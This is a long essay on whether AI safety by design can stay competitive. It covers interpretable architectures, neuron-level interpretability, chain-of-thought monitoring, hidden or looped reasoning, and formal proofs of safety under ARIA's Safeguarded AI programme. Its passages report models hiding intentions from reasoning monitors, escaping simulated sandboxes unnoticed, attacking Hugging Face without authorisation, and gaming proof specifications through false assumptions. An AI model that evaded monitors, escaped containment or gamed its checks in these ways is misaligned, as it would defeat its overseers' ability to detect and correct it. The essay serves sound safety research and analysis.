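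The forum post *Steerling-8B* raises the worry that training a model to match human labels could make it look interpretable while something else drives its decisions. The sum partly answers this, because each concept does change the score by the amount shown. But a label can be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender. They also acknowledge that the eight-billion-weight network that determines which concepts are active remains as opaque as any other. A safety monitor could learn from Steerling that banking influenced a sentence, but not whether the model was planning a fraud.

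How much efficiency a readable design loses probably depends on how much of the computation people want to be able to read. Weight sparsity exposes every connection and makes a model at least 100 times less efficient, while the concept module exposes only the last step and seems to reduce efficiency little.

### Reading ordinary networks after training

Most interpretability researchers leave the network as it is and try to understand it after training. For several years, their main tool was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Madsen and colleagues object that nothing in ordinary training makes such features the real units of computation. They cite evidence that autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different features.

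In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that this detour was mostly unnecessary and that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. The most famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that the two share.

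He also reports that almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. With later architectural improvements, and no change in the network's size or training data, 99% to 100% were. Engineers made those improvements only to help deep networks learn better. If the result holds more widely, work on capability has been making networks easier to interpret by accident, which is the reverse of a safety tax.

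Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main function, if a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. Two papers are consistent with this estimate. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them, and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

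One of their neurons is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the Gospel of John. The neuron adds the word "John" in both cases, so the mixture is less random than it looks. Korznikov and colleagues' test considered only what activates neurons, which may help explain why ordinary neurons did so badly in it.

Cammarata presents the optimistic reading as a working hypothesis, and not everyone accepts it. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models.

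Scale is another difficulty. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rises about twentyfold. Even if each neuron is clear by itself, a person can't follow that many at once. Cammarata proposes having AI agents run the experiments in very large numbers, but people would then have to trust the agents' summaries.

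In December 2026 Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team would move from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. A full account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were working better. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on these tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

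If such tools become reliable, they will remove most of the commercial case for special architectures, because they leave the model's abilities intact and developers can apply them to whatever system is most capable at the time. A company that can already see what its ordinary model is doing would gain little from a readable design that arrives two years late or needs a hundred times the computation. People who accept the four-premise argument should welcome reliable tools, because they would make end-to-end systems safer without making them less competitive.

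How reliable the tools need to be depends on their purpose. A monitor is useful if it catches most attempts at deception, even when much of the network remains unexplained. Proving that a model contains no dangerous mechanism requires a nearly complete explanation of the network. If researchers explained 99% of the neurons in a model with ten million, the remaining 100,000 could still contain a dangerous mechanism, since a circuit can be as small as the 12-node quotation-mark circuit. Networks built to be interpretable were meant to make a complete explanation possible, but so far they have done so only for tiny circuits and small tables of data.

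Readable networks can also help test interpretability tools. In an ordinary network, nobody knows the true features to compare a tool's results with. Korznikov and colleagues knew which neurons their sparse network was using, so they could check how well other methods recovered them. A sparse autoencoder's features had an average similarity of 0.47 to the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Transcoders, which are trained to reproduce a layer's whole calculation, reached 0.71.

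Ordinary networks may also not stay as readable as Cammarata finds them. InceptionV1's successors became clearer through changes that engineers made for other reasons, and a similar change could make later networks harder to read. Developers who want to keep a network readable would then have to measure readability during training and reject some designs that perform better, which is a mild form of safety by design.

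## Systems that work in readable steps

Engineers can make an AI system easier to follow even if its networks remain opaque. They split a task into steps and have each step produce something a person can read, such as a list of sources or a partial calculation. This design protects people only if the readable output determines the final result, and it will stay in use only if these systems can compete with ones that don't have to produce such output.

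### Plans for dividing up the work

In 2019 Eric Drexler, best known for early work on nanotechnology, published *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He expected advanced AI to be a growing collection of services, including services that develop new services, rather than the single self-improving agent that many researchers pictured at the time. He expected this because AI research consists of tasks, like other work, and developers automate tasks piece by piece. Each service would have a limited job, a budget and a deadline. A translation service might be far better than any human translator and still have no plans beyond the current document.

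Drexler argued that AI services could give people the benefits of superintelligence without a superintelligent agent. He accepted that the services' inner workings might be opaque. In his proposal, developers would keep control by deciding what each service received and passed on, and by having independently built services check each other's work.

Language models then made Drexler's forecast look doubtful. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write simple programs after a single training run, so its breadth came from one general network rather than many specialist systems. In 2023 he adapted the idea to such models, proposing that some copies suggest plans, others criticise them, and people choose. A similar division of roles is now common in safety work. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes using one frontier agent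 to monitor another as typical. But similar models may share blind spots, which Drexler's independently built services were meant to avoid.

In 2022, Ought, a nonprofit research laboratory, summed up a related idea as "supervise process, not outcomes." In a process-based system, people break a task into steps they understand and check how the system does each one, whereas an outcome-based system is trained as a whole on its final results. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought argued that process-based systems would be more useful where nobody can check the outcome soon enough, as in long-range forecasting or policy. They also expected process-based systems to be safer, since a system trained on outcomes may learn to exploit how people measure success. They thought either kind could still prevail, and that outcome-based systems would be harder to abandon once established.

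In 2023, Ought reported some success with splitting questions about scientific papers into smaller questions, inspecting where the answers went wrong, and repairing those steps. The share of clinical trials for which the system correctly described the placebo rose from 25% to 65%, and accuracy on questions about language-processing papers rose from 38% to 69%. The lower figures came from giving a simple prompt to the same generation of language models, which performed poorly on long papers. Readable steps can therefore make a weak model much more useful, but a stronger model may need fewer of them. Ought's AI research assistant, Elicit, became a separate company that year.

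Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) was the most restrictive plan. It proposed systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". The company wanted to reproduce the logical steps of human thought, without simulating a brain, in components that engineers understand. It planned to use as little unexplained computation as possible and keep track of where it was. Conjecture modeled this approach on Rust, a programming language that prevents a class of memory errors by default and makes programmers mark any code that gives up the protection.

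Conjecture aimed to keep a system's abilities within a roughly human range, where laws and institutions already work tolerably well. Its test was whether a user could replace a person in any procedure with one of these systems without greatly changing how the procedure runs. Conjecture did not think such systems would be safe without supervision or in malicious hands. It hoped people could use them to solve the harder problems of AI safety before anyone deployed an AGI.

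Conjecture conceded that this was a slower path to AGI. In a footnote, it compared its own approach to Deep Blue, which relied on bespoke human work, and the usual approach to AlphaZero, which was stronger and in some sense simpler. The company relied on governments to restrain faster developers, so its plan did not require it to be the fastest.

In its plans for 2025, Conjecture still wanted to write as much of a system as possible in ordinary code and confine neural networks to small, well-tested roles. But it could not afford to train a more legible language model from scratch, so it was fine-tuning existing ones and trying to predict what they would learn. A reader objected that developers often give up legibility to gain capability and might do so within this approach too. Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, replied that this was ultimately a problem for governance. No system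 of this kind is among today's leading models. As with MIRI, there is no finished system to compare with them, so nobody has measured how far behind it would be.

### Rewarding answers or rewarding steps

Dividing a task into steps lets errors compound, as they do between the modules of a self-driving car. If a system takes ten steps, gets each one right 95% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, it completes about 60% of its tasks correctly. If checking raises the accuracy of each step to 99%, it completes about 90%. End-to-end training can instead teach later parts of a system to make up for the weaknesses of earlier ones, in ways that may not make sense to a reader.

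Training on outcomes does not preserve the meaning of the steps a model writes down. Suppose a model multiplies 12 by 15 by writing that 12 × 10 is 130 and 12 × 5 is 50, then adding these to get 180. Both products are wrong, but the errors cancel out. Rewarding the right answer makes the whole passage more likely next time, including the two mistakes. The reward would be the same if the model had worked out the answer internally and the written steps had nothing to do with it.

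In 2022, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared training on final answers alone with training on reasoning steps, using school mathematics problems. The two methods produced about as many right answers, but with training on final answers alone, more of those answers came with faulty reasoning. A developer who looked only at the number of right answers would have seen no reason to pay people to label steps.

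OpenAI found such a reason the following year. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps in solutions to harder problems and used them to train a network that scores reasoning. They trained a second network to score solutions by their final answers. A language model then wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and each scorer picked the one it rated highest. The step scorer picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, and the answer scorer for 72.4%. Here, scoring the steps improved performance, so the safety tax was negative.

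In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its paper on R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero with simple automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer was correct or a program passed its tests. On problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its reasoning became longer without anyone requiring it. The reasoning also became harder to read and mixed languages.

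DeepSeek had also tried rewarding individual steps, and listed this among its unsuccessful attempts. It was hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether one was correct. Automatic labels were not good enough, and human labels would not scale. During training, the model could also exploit the network that scored the steps, and retraining that network to prevent this took more resources. DeepSeek concluded that step scorers are useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search, but that in its large-scale training the benefit was small compared with the extra computation.

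This is compatible with OpenAI's result. Lightman and colleagues used the step scorer to choose among solutions from a model that was no longer changing, so the model could not learn to exploit the scorer's weaknesses. DeepSeek trained a model against a step scorer, so the model could earn reward by exploiting any weakness in the scorer. Step-by-step supervision may therefore work better for checking a finished model than for training one.

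DeepSeek also tried guided search, like that in DeepMind's Go programs. The system broke an answer into parts and used a learned estimate of quality to decide which partial answers to extend. But there are far more ways to continue a text than moves in a chess position. Limiting how far the search could branch left it stuck on mediocre answers, and the network that estimated quality was difficult to train. Search helped a finished model, but DeepSeek could not get the model to keep improving by learning from its own searches.

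These failures only partly support the bitter lesson, though people sometimes cite them as another win for it. The failure of step rewards fits fairly well, since people's judgments about good reasoning are a form of human knowledge. The failure of guided search does not fit, because search is one of the two general methods that Sutton recommends. Both results come from one company with a limited budget, and DeepSeek cautioned that they do not show the methods can't work. Most importantly, Ought had recommended process supervision mainly for questions whose answers nobody can check. The R1 experiments did not test those, because DeepSeek was training on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

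### Readable reasoning nobody planned

R1 and the other reasoning models of that period still wrote out their reasoning. Their developers had found that writing things down made models better at hard problems, and had not adopted a proposal for readable AI. In 2022 Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google gave a large language model a few examples of school mathematics problems to imitate. The model solved 57% of new problems when the examples included written working, compared with 18% when they contained only answers.

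Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains the effect in terms of depth, which is how far a model can take a problem in a single step of computation. A network with 100 layers performs at most 100 operations in succession before it has to produce a word. It then starts again at the first layer with that word as an extra input. After 1,000 words of this running text, called the chain of thought, it has gone through its layers 1,000 times, so a calculation can be up to 100,000 layers long. Later steps can also look up some of the network's earlier internal states, but only the written word carries a finished result back to the first layer.

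For a time, then, readability and capability went together. The structure that made the systems readable also let a model use more computing power by writing more. It met Hoogland's demand for safety methods that improve with computation, although no one had designed it for safety.

Chain-of-thought reasoning also proved useful for oversight. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of misbehaviour it catches by the share of innocent behaviour it doesn't flag. A monitor that achieves 90% on both scores 0.81, and one that flags everything scores zero.

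A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of what happens inside it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers put hints in questions and found that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, and R1 about 39%. Developers can't fix this by rewarding reasoning that looks innocent. OpenAI found that a model trained this way could keep misbehaving while its reasoning no longer revealed the intention.

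In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, researchers from several rival companies called readable reasoning a new and fragile opportunity and asked the industry to protect it (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They recommended that developers consider how their training and design decisions would affect it.

Some results were reassuring. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes how training on checkable answers can make reasoning easier to monitor even when no one aims for this, so outcome training does not always make reasoning less readable. OpenAI found that models were less able to control what their reasoning shows when they reasoned for longer or had more training after pretraining. It judged the risk to monitoring to be low at the time.

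### Why the reasoning is becoming less informative

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was less confident. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on interviews with 25 experts to examine how oversight might deteriorate. By December the institute had test results. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) call an agent monitorable to the extent that others can catch it doing something undesirable. They found that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

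The clearest change is that models can do more reasoning without writing it down. AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write any working, and rated the problems by how long a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take the student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model. If the same holds outside mathematics, monitoring written reasoning is reliable only when a task requires more thought than the model can do without writing.

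Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when the testers asked them to, though keeping this up over tens of thousands of words was still difficult. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models do it in ordinary use.

Another test gives some idea of how monitoring would work without readable reasoning. Models tried to escape simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor had access only to their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all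 of the attempts that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI have reported declines in their own latest models too. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues looked for the causes by measuring how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write. Unwritten reasoning improved with some architecture changes and whenever pretraining made a model better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the written reasoning, so the earlier reassurance looks less secure. The researchers call both measurements imperfect stand-ins for monitorability,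 but conclude that models will become harder to monitor by reading their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

The finding about pretraining is the more troubling one for safety by design. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better. Lowering it is the basic aim of pretraining, and more computation reliably does so. One plausible explanation for the link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning is that people leave out many steps when they write, so a model has to fill in those steps internally to predict their next sentence well. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that this correlation is strong and asks every leading laboratory to publish the relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done.

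If the link is causal, the protection from written reasoning weakens as models get larger, even when developers don't change the architecture. This supports the conclusion of the bitter lesson argument, but for a different reason from Sutton's. Larger models depend less on written reasoning because they can do more of the reasoning before they write anything, not because it contains outdated human expertise that holds them back.

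### What hidden reasoning offers

Some architectures are designed to reduce a model's need to write out intermediate steps. This is appealing because a written word carries much less information than a network's internal state can hold. Choosing one word from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys about 17 bits, while an internal state might consist of 10,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or 160,000 bits. Much of that capacity may be useless, but a model that passes its state forward directly does not have to compress a half-formed result into a word.

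In 2024, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta compared hidden and written reasoning in GPT-2, a small and by then old language model. On school mathematics, the model answered 42.9% of questions correctly with written reasoning and 34.1% with hidden reasoning, though hidden reasoning took about a third as many steps. On a logic task that required planning ahead, it was right 97.0% of the time with hidden reasoning and 77.5% with written reasoning. The researchers suggested that the model can keep several possible next steps open in its internal state instead of committing to one in writing.

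Recurrent depth is a less radical change. A model with this design, also called a looped transformer, sends its internal state through the same group of layers several times before producing a word. Looping 20 layers four times gives a depth of 80 with the weights of only 20. In 2025 Geiping, McLeish and colleagues trained such a model with 3.5 billion weights. It kept improving on reasoning tests as they added loops, up to about the computation that a model with 50 billion weights would use. Looping therefore mainly saves memory, though it also avoids the computation the model would otherwise have used to write out its reasoning.

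In September 2026, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, says the technique was attractive because it lowered computing costs when many businesses were complaining about the price of the best models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring reasoning. He said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and colleagues added that OpenAI had limited the recurrence to keep the reasoning legible.

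Twice the depth does not seem enough to explain the rise from six minutes to 40 in AISI's test, though the two figures measure different things. Better pretraining probably accounts for part of it, which would fit OpenAI's later study and Pachocki's prediction that monitoring would become harder for reasons other than architecture. It is also unclear how much the loops contribute to Astra's quality. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, called Astra the best model he had used but noted that it was not far ahead of its rivals on a combined test of coding agents. No one outside OpenAI can compare it with a version without recurrence.

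### Paying for readable reasoning

Developers have accepted small losses in performance to keep reasoning readable. Because R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, DeepSeek started R1 on a few thousand readable examples and added a reward for keeping its reasoning in one language. DeepSeek reported that this reward slightly reduced performance, but used it anyway because people preferred the result. OpenAI's limit on looping is another example if it reduces performance at all.

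*Monitoring Monitorability* suggests running a smaller model that thinks for longer instead of a large model that thinks briefly. The smaller model can match the larger one's ability and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computation. This option needs no new architecture, and a company could reserve it for agents that have access to something dangerous.

It is harder to say how much tax the market would bear. If hidden reasoning halved a rival's cost per answer, a readable model of equal quality would cost twice as much per answer, a tax of 100%. That is ten times the level that Leike thought might already be prohibitive. But readable reasoning has some commercial value, because developers use it to find faults in training and customers can use it to see why an agent deleted a file. In July 2026 several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without authorisation. Peter Wildeford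 of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened. Such an incident harms the developer's reputation as well as the victim, which gives the developer a reason to pay for readable reasoning.

The reason weakens if competitors stop keeping their systems' steps readable. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-authored the 2025 paper that asked developers to report losses of this kind. The red line was a recommendation, with no agreed measurement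 and no penalty.

An agreement against recurrent depth would be fairly simple to describe, but it would not cover pretraining. To stop unwritten reasoning from improving, developers might have to accept models that are worse at predicting text, and therefore probably worse at most other things. That would sacrifice far more capability than giving up one architecture, and no leading company has offered to do it for the sake of readable reasoning.

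## Formal world models and proofs of safety

In guaranteed safe AI, the family of designs that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues described in 2024, an AI system has to supply a mathematical proof that what it proposes is safe. A small program checks the proof, and the proposal goes ahead only if the proof is correct. Anyone who monitors an AI system's written reasoning, by contrast, has to judge whether that reasoning is honest and complete.

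The design has three parts. The formal world model describes how the system's actions affect the world outside it, and the safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable proof certificate that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is correct. If the model is wrong, the verifier can approve a harmful action even when the proof has no errors.

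A specification can also be probabilistic. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the thesis of a British research programme on such designs, gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. Without that comparison, a hospital system could fail its specification just because some patients die whatever it does.

### A battery on a small grid

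Suppose an AI system controls a large battery on a small electricity grid, where the frequency should stay close to 50 hertz (Hz). The frequency rises when the grid receives more power than customers use, and falls when it receives less. Let x be the deviation from 50 Hz, u the power in megawatts (MW) that the battery feeds into the grid, and d the surplus from everything else. A negative u means that the battery is charging. The world model is one equation for the deviation a second later:

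x′ = x + 0.01(u + d)

The model also limits u to between −20 and 20, and d to between −10 and 10. The specification is that x always stays between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose the frequency is 50.35 Hz, and the AI system proposes to discharge at 10 MW because the price of electricity is high. In the worst case, d is 10 and x′ is 0.35 + 0.01(10 + 10) = 0.55. That exceeds the limit, so no valid proof exists and the verifier rejects the action. If the system proposes to charge at 5 MW instead, x′ will lie between 0.20 and 0.40. The two sums that give those bounds are the certificate, and the verifier allows the action.

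A safe step could still lead to a state from which no safe step is possible, so the designers also need to prove that a safe step is always available. At the upper limit, where x is 0.5, charging at full power brings x′ down to 0.40 or less, and discharging does the same in reverse at the lower limit. A simple backup controller can therefore always keep the grid within its limits if the AI system fails to supply a proof. If the model is true, the frequency never leaves the permitted range, however clever or ill-intentioned the AI system is.

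But this model leaves out the battery's charge. A full battery can't absorb 20 MW, so after a long surplus the backup would fail and the frequency would exceed 50.5 Hz, even though every proof was correct. Engineers can add the charge to the model once someone notices the omission. They would then find that no controller can meet the specification if a surplus can last forever, so they would need either to assume a realistic limit on how long it lasts or to add a way to switch off generators.

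### Finding a proof and checking one

Finding a proof requires searching through possible sequences of steps. If there are 20 plausible steps at each point and the proof is 30 steps long, there are about 10^39 sequences to consider. A proof checker only has to confirm the 30 steps of the finished proof, so people can accept a proof from an AI system they don't trust.

For a controller that runs continuously, the proof often relies on a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state of the system a number that, rather like energy, falls at each step until the system settles. If the battery charges at 40 MW for every hertz of excess frequency, and we ignore d, then x′ = 0.6x. The square of the deviation, x², is a Lyapunov function here because (0.6x)² = 0.36x², so it falls to 36% of its value each second.

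Nobody could write such a formula by hand for a national grid controlled by a neural network. Ammann proposes instead training a second neural network, which she calls a neural certificate, to act as the formula. Training it may take a lot of computation, but checking it should take far less, and people have to trust only the checker.

Checking can take a lot of computation, though, because the property has to hold in every state. If a checker divides each variable's range into 100 intervals, two variables give 10,000 combinations and ten give 10^20. Better methods rule out large regions at once, but this growth helps explain why most proofs about neural networks have concerned small networks.

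### ARIA changes course

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the first author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal, and will run until the end of 2027.

ARIA's original plan had three technical areas. The first would build languages for world models and specifications, and software for checking certificates. The second would train specialised AI systems to use these tools. The third would apply them to physical systems such as energy grids and supply chains. ARIA hoped the results would build agreement that powerful AI should affect the world only through "gatekeepers" that check proofs.

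ARIA also funded work on who should decide what counts as safe. In 2025, its *Safeguarded AI* page listed six teams working on topics such as AI that follows the law and ways to combine people's preferences about risk.

ARIA dropped the plan for specialised AI systems first. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview from November 2025, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general models would soon have many of the abilities he needed "by default". Applications for the machine-learning funding were about to close, and he had already told colleagues he would probably select none of the teams. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised he could, and quickly agreed.

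ARIA then dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems. They were meant to demonstrate a way of deploying AI with much less risk than a general-purpose chatbot poses. According to a later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The first-round projects continued, including one whose team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

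Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, succeeded him as director. In her May 2026 thesis, she explained that the £18 million for machine learning went to the tools instead. She also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

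Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for connections that now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them. An earlier DARPA programme, HACMS, had produced verified software that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. ARIA's call for proposals asked some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. The track for building and verifying components now takes applications on a rolling basis, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. Several of the ARIA programme's mathematical projects have closed, but others continue, including one on certificates for systems that behave partly at random.

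The cancelled machine-learning work supports Sutton's argument. ARIA had set aside £18 million for specialised AI, but general models made the investment look pointless before ARIA had chosen a team. But the tools ARIA kept become more useful as general models improve, because a better model can find more proofs for the same checker to verify. Dalrymple expects AI companies to train their models on these tools. A model can cheat on a set of tests by writing a program that works only for those tests, but a proof has to cover every case. So the technical design adapted quite well to the bitter lesson.

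It gave up more on the political side. The first plan was to put a gatekeeper between powerful AI and the world, but the new one mainly protects other software from AI systems that have no gatekeeper. A verified firewall may keep out attackers, but it does not restrain a frontier model that a company has already given access to its computers. This retreat happened because powerful models became available too soon and governments did not agree to require proofs, not because of Sutton's lesson. It is therefore better evidence for the third and fourth premises, about what people choose and when.

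### Computation spent on proofs

Formal verification used to take years of expert work. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of code and a machine-checked proof that it does what its specification requires for every input. The effort such proofs took rose steeply with the size of the program. If AI systems can do most of the work, verification should become cheaper as computation does, and several results from 2026 suggest this is happening.

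AI agents running an internal Anthropic model produced a machine-checked version of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The technology news site SiliconANGLE reports that mathematicians had expected the task to take several years, and that several dozen agents generated six billion tokens of output. The final theorem depends on 29,511 others, all of which Anthropic rechecked.

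According to Anthropic, the first attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after the company moved them to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University researchers that maps which theorems depend on which, so that agents can decide what to prove next. The map is engineered structure, but it contains no advice on number theory, so it is the kind of structure that makes use of computation.

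The software results are closer to what ARIA wants. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The project turned each test into a formal statement that the program never crashes on any input of up to 64 megabytes. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, too many to test them all.

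Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof for Rocq, a program that checks formal proofs. A typical compiled program of 18,000 machine instructions needed around 600,000 lines of proof, or more than 30 per instruction, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. In the process, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow, a kind of error that attackers often exploit.

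For comparison, the landmark 2005 proof that four colours are enough for any map took about 60,000 lines of Rocq, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). The proof for one library program is now ten times as long, and the whole project is 3,000 times as long. Length is a poor measure of difficulty, and machine-written proofs may be needlessly long, but no team of people could have written these. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, writes that formal verification had long been too expensive for almost everyone.

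Other groups are working to verify more of the system beneath a program. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers everything a Linux process does while it runs one compiled program on x86, a very common type of processor. Frontier models did this work with expert guidance. The proof concerns the machine code itself, so there is no need to assume that the compiler translated the source code correctly.

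Proofs like these need not make software slower. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* mentions an AI agent from Harmonic that fixed bugs in an arithmetic library and proved a faster version equivalent to the original. In Hubinger's terms, such a proof affects how quickly developers can finish a system but not how well the system performs, though it may improve performance if it gives developers the confidence to release a faster version. A gatekeeper that checks every action, as on the battery grid, does delay each one.

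Computation has clearly made proofs easier to produce. But the verified software all runs on machines that people designed and can describe exactly, so these results are much weaker evidence that anyone can prove things about a hospital or an economy.

### The model and the specification

The proofs about open-source libraries are also limited. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover only specified entry points to each library, and only within a model of a particular processor and operating system. A library could meet the specification and still return wrong answers without crashing. Claude proved the stronger result that zlib, the data-compression code in the Linux kernel, follows its published standard, but most programs have no such standard.

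Palina Tolmach and Natalie Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of analysis. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), they argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing what to prove and what to prove it about. A proof checker cannot establish whether a model matches the real program, or whether a specification captures what people want. When a language model writes the program model, the specification and the proof, and nobody reviews the program model or the specification, errors in either can go unnoticed.

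In one example, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a program that keeps data consistent across several computers. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of Etcd's algorithm from a paper's appendix. This formal model passed every check but bore little resemblance to the actual code. In the same group's tests, formal models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% for correct grammar but only about 46% for agreement with the programs they were supposed to describe.

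Errors in specifications can be harder to notice. Researchers gave a translation system the deliberately false statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 45, because adding two to the exponent multiplies the result by nine. The system translated the statement into formal language but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and any conclusion follows from an impossible condition, so the formal version of the false statement was provable.

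An AI system rewarded for finished proofs has an incentive to do the same. On the battery grid, it could assume that d is always zero, which would make almost every action look safe. Asking another language model to check the specification helps only partly. In a study cited by Tolmach and Klaus, such models missed a quarter of the faulty specifications.

The proofs can still be useful, for example in finding bugs. Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code product at Anthropic, got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts that asked an AI model to formalise some software. A bug is real however it is found, but a claim that no bugs remain depends on the formal model and the specification. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the field but does not feel much more confident in a system after hearing that it has been formally verified.

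### People who audit what AI writes

Supporters reply that AI systems can write the models and specifications too, as long as people audit them. Auditing a specification is more practical than auditing a proof because the specification is usually far shorter. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, an account by the company Succinct of checking cryptography, reports that most of the human labour went into statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. Reviewers can have to read a thousand lines of formal text for a full protocol, but the company found this significantly easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand. Claude helped by setting the formal statements beside English versions.

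Ammann wants tools that also look for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. For the battery grid, such a tool might simulate an hour of surplus power and show the backup controller pushing 20 megawatt-hours into a battery that holds 10. A reviewer who had never thought about the battery's charge would see at once that the model omits it.

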